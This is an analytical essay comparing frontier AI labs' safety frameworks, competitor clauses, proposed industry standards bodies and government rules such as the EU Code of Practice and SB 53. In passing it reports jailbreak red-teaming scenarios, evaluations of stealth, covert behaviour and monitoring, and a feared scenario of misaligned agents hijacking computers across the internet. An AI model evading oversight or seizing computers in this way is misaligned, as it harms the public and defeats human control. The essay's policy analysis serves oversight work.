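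Thresholds for novel weapons would be harder to standardise, because replacing a specialist and assisting one are different abilities. A common standard could test for both and report the results separately. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind could translate its CCL into something like OpenAI's High level by listing the attacks it considers high-impact. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it would first have to adopt one.

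The thresholds for the pace of AI research all measure the same quantity, so with a common baseline anyone could convert one into another by arithmetic. But Anthropic would still act at double the pace, and OpenAI's Critical threshold would still be five times the pace. The companies disagree about how early to treat acceleration as dangerous, and a shared vocabulary would make that disagreement easier to see but would not resolve it.

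The thresholds for replacing researchers are closer. If Google DeepMind's "any team" means every team, it comes near to Anthropic's whole research staff, but the two companies set different cost limits. Replacing a $10 million research group for $40 million would be within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost, but Google DeepMind would probably not consider it comparable to the human cost.

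For misalignment, Google DeepMind's test of stealth and situational awareness could cover the part of Anthropic's threshold that concerns the model's abilities. Each company would also have to disclose what access it gives the model and how much its staff rely on it, because testing the model alone cannot establish either.

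## What each framework requires once a threshold is crossed

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its new model can guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a known pathogen. It had planned to give the model to its staff on 1 April and to the public on 1 June. The model would reach OpenAI's High threshold, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and, very probably, Google DeepMind's CCL for CBRN threats. The table shows what each company would have to do under its current framework.

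| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Required before external release | Will maintain or improve ASL-3 protections; no separate deadline for a new model | Will review the remaining risk, with a safety case, before external release |
| Protection of the weights | Required during development, at OpenAI's High standard | Will maintain or improve ASL-3 security | Must be adequate in Google DeepMind's judgement; Security Level 2+ is only recommended |
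| Use by staff | No misuse safeguards required, only security controls | No specific limit | Nothing required beyond ordinary controls |
| Halt to training | Only at the Critical level | None required; may pause | Only if security is inadequate |
| Halt to release | Until safeguards are sufficient | None required; may pause | Until reviewers accept the remaining risk |
| Publication | Will publish test results and safeguards for major deployments | Will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable | No commitment to publish |
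| Notice to government | None required by the Preparedness Framework | None required | Aims to share information if the risk is material and unmitigated |

### Before the public release

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards by 1 June or postpone the release. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. Google DeepMind has the same deadline, because its reviewers must accept the remaining risk before general release.

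Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, so they should already be running when the new model arrives. It does not commit to adding anything by 1 June. The existing protections are enough if the filters that worked for the last model also work for the new one. But if the new model can assemble a dangerous answer from a series of harmless-looking questions, the same filters might let more dangerous answers through.

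### While only staff can use the model

OpenAI's security requirements apply during development, and the framework has no grace period for adding controls, so OpenAI would need them in place from the day it got the test result.

None of the three companies has to put misuse filters on the model before its own staff use it for biology. Google DeepMind says background checks and access restrictions currently deal with the risk of insider misuse. That is plausible, since employees are fewer and easier to identify than the public, but an outsider who took over an employee's account might get the model without the safeguards on the public version. OpenAI has since gone further in practice and, according to its November account of managing frontier risk, now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

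If the company cancelled the June release and kept the model for its staff, the public might never hear of it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models only if they pose greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so they would not cover a model that is only more capable in biology. OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments, and Google DeepMind does not promise to publish any. The frameworks would therefore allow all three companies to disclose nothing, though laws may require more.

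None of them would have to tell a government on 1 March either. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities only if the risk is unmitigated, so this might no longer apply once safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company reports safety incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but this applies only after something has gone wrong.

### When training has to stop

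The companies' duties differ most if the March tests show something worse, for example that the model could replace a leading specialist and enable a well-funded team to design a new pathogen as dangerous as any known one.

OpenAI would rate this model Critical and would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. Before continuing, it would also need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. But OpenAI would write the standard itself, as it did for Astra, and nobody outside the company would have to approve it.

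Anthropic's plan for novel weapons is mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause, so crossing a biological threshold no longer obliges it to stop. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

Google DeepMind has no higher biological threshold, so its duties would not change. It could continue training as long as it judged the weights secure enough. The same discovery could therefore stop training at OpenAI but not at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

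### What counts as safe enough

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure how well it works and what level it must reach. They might measure how much effort skilled testers need to find a jailbreak, how often monitors miss dangerous requests, or how many new accounts a banned user can open unnoticed.

But the framework contains none of these levels. The newsletter AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered version 2 better organised than the beta, but complained that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance required. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

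Google DeepMind asks whether releasing a model would increase the likelihood of harm by more than an acceptable amount. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", so it may accept more risk if the alternative would have serious drawbacks. Evidence that attackers could easily get around the safeguards would count against a release, as would a history of frequent attempts to misuse similar models.

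Anthropic must say in its Risk Report whether it believes it meets its own recommendation for the industry. For known weapons, it recommends that developers have a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic can still release a model that falls short of the recommendation if it thinks the benefits are large enough, but it must admit the shortfall.

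Suppose ten experts test the model's safeguards by attacking them for 40 hours each. Two find jailbreaks that produce detailed advice on weapons, and the company can fix each jailbreak within a week.

- OpenAI would have to reject the claim that the model resists jailbreaks if it had decided beforehand that nobody should succeed within 40 hours. It could still argue that its monitors would catch a real attacker in time.
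- Google DeepMind would probably need better safeguards. But if another company already offered an equally capable model that was easier to jailbreak, it could conclude that its own release would add little risk.
- Anthropic would have to decide whether attackers could get past its safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably", as its recommendation puts it. A jailbreak that lasts a week might not count. If it did, Anthropic would have to disclose the shortfall, but could go ahead.

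Anthropic would have to publish its reasoning, but no particular test result would make the model fail.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a more demanding procedure. The framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, far below the level of harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification.

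### The clauses on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

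In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release even if OpenAI never used the special clause, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much this risk affected its decision.

Anthropic's clauses are in Appendix A of its policy and mostly concern raising its standards:

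- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay until it can.
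- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so the commitments to delay would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology. For such a model, Anthropic would only have to try to match a competitor's better safeguard.

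### Why a company might want such a clause

A company that holds back alone may not make anyone safer. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's public model, the company's stricter filters will mainly inconvenience honest researchers. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

The argument about filters is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker when the model runs only on the rival's servers, because the rival might repair its safeguards a month later, when the other company might already have weakened its own in response. The argument also requires the two models to be equally useful to attackers, which is hard for one company to establish about another company's model.

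### How two companies can lower the floor

The objection is that the rival may have a similar clause. Suppose Company A and Company B have equally capable models, and each model's safeguards let through 1% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Attackers use whichever model has weaker safeguards. Each company lets itself make changes that raise attackers' current success rate by at most half a percentage point.

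| Move | What happens | A lets through | B lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both have strong safeguards | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | B loosens its filters after customers complain | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | A treats B's 1.5% as the existing risk and adds half a point | 2% | 1.5% |
| 3 | B treats A's 2% as the existing risk and adds half a point | 2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | A does the same again | 3% | 2.5% |

After ten moves, attackers succeed 6% of the time, up from 1% at the start. Each company could truthfully say that none of its decisions raised the rate by more than half a percentage point.

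The slide continues because the companies keep updating the baseline they measure risk against. If they always measured from the original 1%, neither could go above 1.5%. The slide also depends on each company being free to become less careful than the other.

OpenAI's clause removes that freedom. After B's first move, A could loosen its safeguards only to about 1.4%. If B had the same clause, it could not use A's change as a reason to loosen further. But A would still have loosened its safeguards because of B, and if B had no such clause and kept loosening its own, A could do the same while staying slightly stricter than B. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but the company does not say whether it would measure from the original level or the latest one.

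The clause also depends on the companies knowing whose safeguards are stronger. If each company's tests favour its own safeguards, each could sincerely believe it was still the more careful of the two and keep loosening those safeguards.

Google DeepMind gives the example of a rival with less effective safeguards than its own, but does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's. Under its framework, matching other developers' security for model weights can be enough. The framework therefore gives less protection than OpenAI's clause against developers weakening their safeguards in response to one another.

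Anthropic's commitments in Appendix A to match other companies may never take effect. They are triggered by other companies' good safeguards, so they can't lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to each other. But if two companies each wait for strong evidence that the other is safe, neither has to act. Anthropic would also be released from its commitment to match a careful company if a third company had weak safeguards.

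Anthropic could still contribute to a gradual rise in risk, because in its Risk Reports it may justify a decision partly by the risk that other developers already create. But it must also report the absolute risk that remains. In the example, readers would see that the rate had risen from 1% to 6%, as well as the latest half-point increase. This is a useful safeguard if the estimate is accurate and Anthropic does not redact it.

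### Who decides and who can overrule them

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | Internal and external experts, as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
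| Who can overrule | The board | The policy gives nobody a general power to do so | Not stated |
| When others must approve | No routine approval | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case depends heavily on risk from other developers | Not stated |

OpenAI gives the decision to one person but has the strongest formal power to reverse it. OpenAI's non-profit parent oversees safety decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, and the non-profit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business must consider only OpenAI's mission when it makes safety decisions.

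These powers matter only if the committee hears about a problem and is willing to act. Version 2 of the framework entitles the committee to reports from management. But in its November account, OpenAI wrote only that the committee and the Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved in its decisions about each stage of a model's lifecycle.

At Anthropic, two people have to reach the decision, which gives some protection against a chief executive rushing it. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Staff can report the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to a member of the board, and management must update the board every quarter on suspected breaches of the policy.

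Outsiders would also learn different things about the biological model. Anthropic would publish its reasoning, but crossing a biological threshold does not automatically trigger external review, which would happen only if the Trust requested it or Anthropic chose it. OpenAI would publish its test results, its reasons for releasing the model and some information about the safeguards, though it could redact or summarise this material. It would bring in outside testers only if it thought the release warranted them.

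OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors do not clearly fill this gap. According to ITPro, the assessors can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the researchers responsible. METR will study alignment and monitoring, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Apollo will look for covert behaviour. But none of these assignments is specifically about whether someone could use a model to make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, did include independent CBRN testing.

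## The case for standards written by the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves when a model is safe enough, and each may take its rivals' behaviour into account. One remedy is for the companies to write common rules. By September 2026, all three were working on a body to write them.

### Why developers think they should write the rules

Developers know the most about their own models. They have the unreleased versions, the training records and the staff who are best at drawing out dangerous abilities. A legislature would have to hire similar experts or take the companies' advice.

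OpenAI compares the shared safety principles it wants to building codes and fire standards, which it credits with saving countless lives. In the United States, private organisations draft most model building codes, but a code binds builders only after a state or city adopts it, and public inspectors then check the work. The comparison suggests that people in the industry may well be the right ones to draft technical rules, but not that they should also enforce them.

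Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic revised its new policy four times in five months, which few legislatures could match. OpenAI has promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support". However, developers can also weaken their rules quickly, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025.

The companies' other main argument is that caution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to be cautious too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and its leaders later acknowledged that the pause had hurt the company competitively. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, these leaders want common standards partly so that developers who put safety first do not lose out.

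Suppose two companies could each spend two more months testing a model before release. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion of business to its rival. Each might wait if it knew the other would, and a common rule could assure them of that. But either company could still gain $2 billion by breaking the rule while the other kept it, so they also need a way to detect and punish breaches.

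Amodei thinks competition can raise standards even without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This approach works best for the leading company, but he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

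### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum, an industry group without regulatory powers, has helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research and has published technical reports on testing dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and choosing safeguards. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

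This is useful, because a company that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival can fix it before attackers try it. But the Forum has not produced a common standard. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been members for three years and still measured biological uplift against different baselines. The Forum did not set out to impose rules, so it has hardly failed at its own aims, but its record suggests that regular meetings and shared reports are not enough to make companies adopt the same thresholds.

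OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a related effort by a group called Appia, which aims to make safety practices work across organisations, countries and supply chains.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* places his proposal about a month after the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, which showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. Developers therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want a more predictable procedure.

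Under the proposal, the AI companies would fund the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The review would develop in stages:

1. Developers voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release.
2. It tests them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for deception and other risks from AI agents.
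3. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

The rules would cover all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

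The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day or so, but the three main developers disagreed about how much power governments should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Altman preferred a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

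Hassabis's plan has two weaknesses as a safety measure. Thirty days is enough for automated tests but probably not for a long laboratory trial, which may be necessary when quick tests are inconclusive. A review before release would also come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hassabis does not explain how a US body would make Chinese companies submit their models. The body could bar those models from the US market, but if a company published a model's weights abroad, attackers could still download them.

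### How FINRA works

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. The firms fund it, mainly through fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members.

FINRA writes its own rules, but important ones generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. FINRA drafts a rule, often after consulting its members and the public, and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Once the rule takes effect, it binds every FINRA member.

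FINRA can examine a firm's books and demand documents and testimony. If it finds a breach, it can settle the case or bring it before a hearing panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from working for any member. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, and a firm or individual can appeal further to the SEC and then a federal court.

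These penalties are effective because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so an expelled firm generally has to give up that business. FINRA is therefore only partly self-regulatory. The industry pays for it and helps to run it, but Congress gave it its power and a federal agency supervises how it uses that power.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

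OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with its rivals on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the body as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the US financial regulator.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

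The new Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. This could help because, under the current frameworks, each company decides what a good outside review looks like and who is qualified to carry it out. If the Authority certified auditors by the same criteria everywhere, readers could compare their findings more easily.

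As of September, the companies had not announced what powers the Authority would have to enforce its standards. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, neither the companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed a launch, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

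He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning more powerful ones. He believed researchers could learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three parts:

- Embedded evaluators: each company gives outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
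- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Embedded evaluators would fill a gap in Hassabis's proposal because they could notice problems long before a release. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement or limit their access.

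Later events provide some evidence for his Race to the Top. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI then reached agreements with outside assessors in November, but gave them less access than Altman had promised. Anthropic's example seems to have changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI still set its own terms.

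Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. One difficulty is competition law, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

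Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
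3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers go further than the three companies' frameworks in some respects. Under the accord, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have an external assessor and a board committee, whereas their own frameworks largely leave outside assessment to the company's discretion. The controls also apply during training, when problems can arise that a review before release would miss.

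But the four layers include no capability thresholds and set no level of acceptable risk. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on external auditors, who assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose one company intends its filters to stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and another intends its filters to stop 90%. If both filters work as planned, both companies could pass the audit, although the second lets through ten times the share of these requests.

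The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could narrow such differences. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

### Joining, failing and leaving

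The table compares these arrangements with FINRA.

| Arrangement | Who can join | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers that meet its membership criteria | It does not audit its members | No regulatory penalty | Any member |
| Hassabis's proposal, voluntary stage | Developers of frontier models | The new body | No penalty specified | Any developer |
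| Hassabis's proposal, compulsory stage | All frontier developers that want to deploy in the US | The new body | It cannot deploy the model in the US | Only those that give up the US market |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; terms for others not announced | Auditors that it certifies | Not announced | Not announced, but no law requires membership |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | An internal team and an external auditor | No new legal penalty | Any signatory |
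| FINRA | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities for the public | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Only those that give up that business |

The voluntary arrangements are weakest when a company has the most to gain from breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a company could make $2 billion by releasing its model while its rival waited. If the Authority had a 50% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. The company could resign its membership before the release unless a contract prevented this. Expulsion would matter only if customers or investors cared about membership.

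Companies might care about belonging to a private standards body. Hassabis expects them to see testing as a mark of prestige, because it would show that their models were at the frontier. A government could buy AI only from members, or insurers could charge non-members more. Members could also deposit money that they would lose if they broke the rules. These measures could give the body considerable influence, but the companies would have to agree to the penalties before they knew which of them would want to break the rules.

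If the Authority had only its three founders as members, xAI or Meta could take customers from them by releasing models with fewer safeguards. The accord includes both companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to the Forum. Adding members would spread the burden more evenly, but it could weaken the standards if every member had to agree to them.

### Would the members be judging themselves?

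Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. Amodei may be sincere, but a general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. Stan reports that Bill Gates also considers self-regulation inadequate.

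A body that its largest members pay for and help to design could favour them. It might choose thresholds that their current models already pass, certify auditors who are reluctant to upset large clients, or require paperwork that a smaller rival cannot afford. This could happen without bad faith, because the founders would probably find their own methods sensible and their staff would have more experience than anyone else involved.

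Supporters can reply that FINRA also depends on its members' money and knowledge, and still fines and expels them. This is a good defence of Hassabis's proposal, which includes a mostly independent board, government backing and a path to compulsory tests. It is much less convincing for the Standards Authority, because the reported plan leaves out the government oversight that checks FINRA's rules and gives its penalties force. The Authority could still appoint an independent board and publish its decisions, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

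In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) calls for independent standard-setting and auditing without a regulator that the White House controls. That would protect the standards from a president who wanted to favour particular companies. But if the independent body had no legal power, a company could ignore its findings with little penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise might have legal consequences, but the commission would have little to enforce if the promise were carefully worded.

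Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would probably have to keep a public agency in charge. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not use that kind of government power without supervision. A Standards Authority that could keep a company's models off the market would likely face the same challenge.

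## The case for standards set by governments

People who want governments to set the standard have two main complaints about voluntary frameworks. First, a company can rewrite its promise when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Second, a promise binds only the company that makes it. If four developers block 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a fifth blocks only half, attackers will go to the fifth, which may never have wanted to join a standards body.

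A legal minimum would also limit how far two rivals could loosen their safeguards in response to each other.

Karpf argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes that direction by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, argues in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Even Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

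A law can create a common standard by specifying what safeguards companies must have. If it only requires each company to publish a framework and follow it, the companies can keep their different standards, though they will find them harder to ignore.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

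The July 2025 Code of Practice sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the Act by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

For each of these dangers, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. A company must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must also outline in its framework the safeguards each tier will require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The three companies' own frameworks offer less than this and leave many future safeguards unspecified.

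Measure 4.1 also requires the company to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to leave a safety margin, since tests may underestimate a model's risk. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take suitable steps, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the same procedure and stop at different levels of risk.

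For misuse and misalignment, Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that hold up when people attack them. It lists examples such as filters, staged access and changes to the model's behaviour, and lets the company choose among them. The Code is more specific about security. Measure 6.1 requires a company to name the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state.

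The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the EU's AI Office before release. It must justify its view that the risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It also needs independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After a serious incident, the company has between two and 15 days to make its first report, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, it has five days.

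The Code therefore standardises the steps of a decision more than the decision itself. But the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce the model's risks, so a company that sets a very lenient tier may have to defend it to the Commission. The public will see less than the Commission, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce risk. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it could exclude a model that a company keeps for its own researchers in California.

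### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors, and how it decides on release. The company may change the framework but must publish its reason for any material change within 30 days.

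New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. Illinois has a related statute, SB 315.

California and New York require a company's framework to cover certain subjects, but let the company decide how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply and how strong those safeguards must be. Both companies would therefore comply if Anthropic kept its threshold for AI research at double the normal pace and OpenAI kept its at five times the 2024 pace.

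Such a law may also discourage firm promises, because a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one company writes that it will repair every serious jailbreak within 48 hours, and another writes that it will respond "as appropriate". If each takes five days to repair one, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine.

The table compares the European and state rules with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

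| Law | Who must have a framework | Who sets the content of safeguards | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Makers of models with systemic risk that sign the Code | The Code sets required elements; the company sets its tiers and acceptable risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can investigate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
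| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The company | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The company | Oversight by a state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The company, above a federal minimum | Annual audit; also a licensed verifier for the largest companies | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

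For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly affect its plans, though a public lawsuit might.

### The documents the companies wrote for these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded by writing an additional document and keeping their original framework separate. OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and likewise kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

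The compliance documents are more alike than the original frameworks in the dangers they cover. OpenAI's document covers the Code's four dangers, and Anthropic's includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, although their original frameworks have no thresholds for several of these. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also covered the Code's four dangers.

The laws have also provided a common measure of harm, which the original frameworks lack. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same figures, as does a draft bill from Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

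The companies have different capability thresholds despite sharing a list of dangers and a casualty figure. The thresholds differ most in practice for automated AI research, which is not among the areas OpenAI names for its compliance document. The companies' main commitments on that danger are still in their voluntary frameworks, where the legal consequences of a breach are less certain.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Anthropic's two documents as a warning that a company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that xAI or Meta, or indeed Anthropic, could not satisfy on paper while missing the point. There is a more charitable explanation, which is that companies try out new ideas more freely in a document that cannot get them fined. The effect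 is the same in either case, since regulators enforce the more cautious document.

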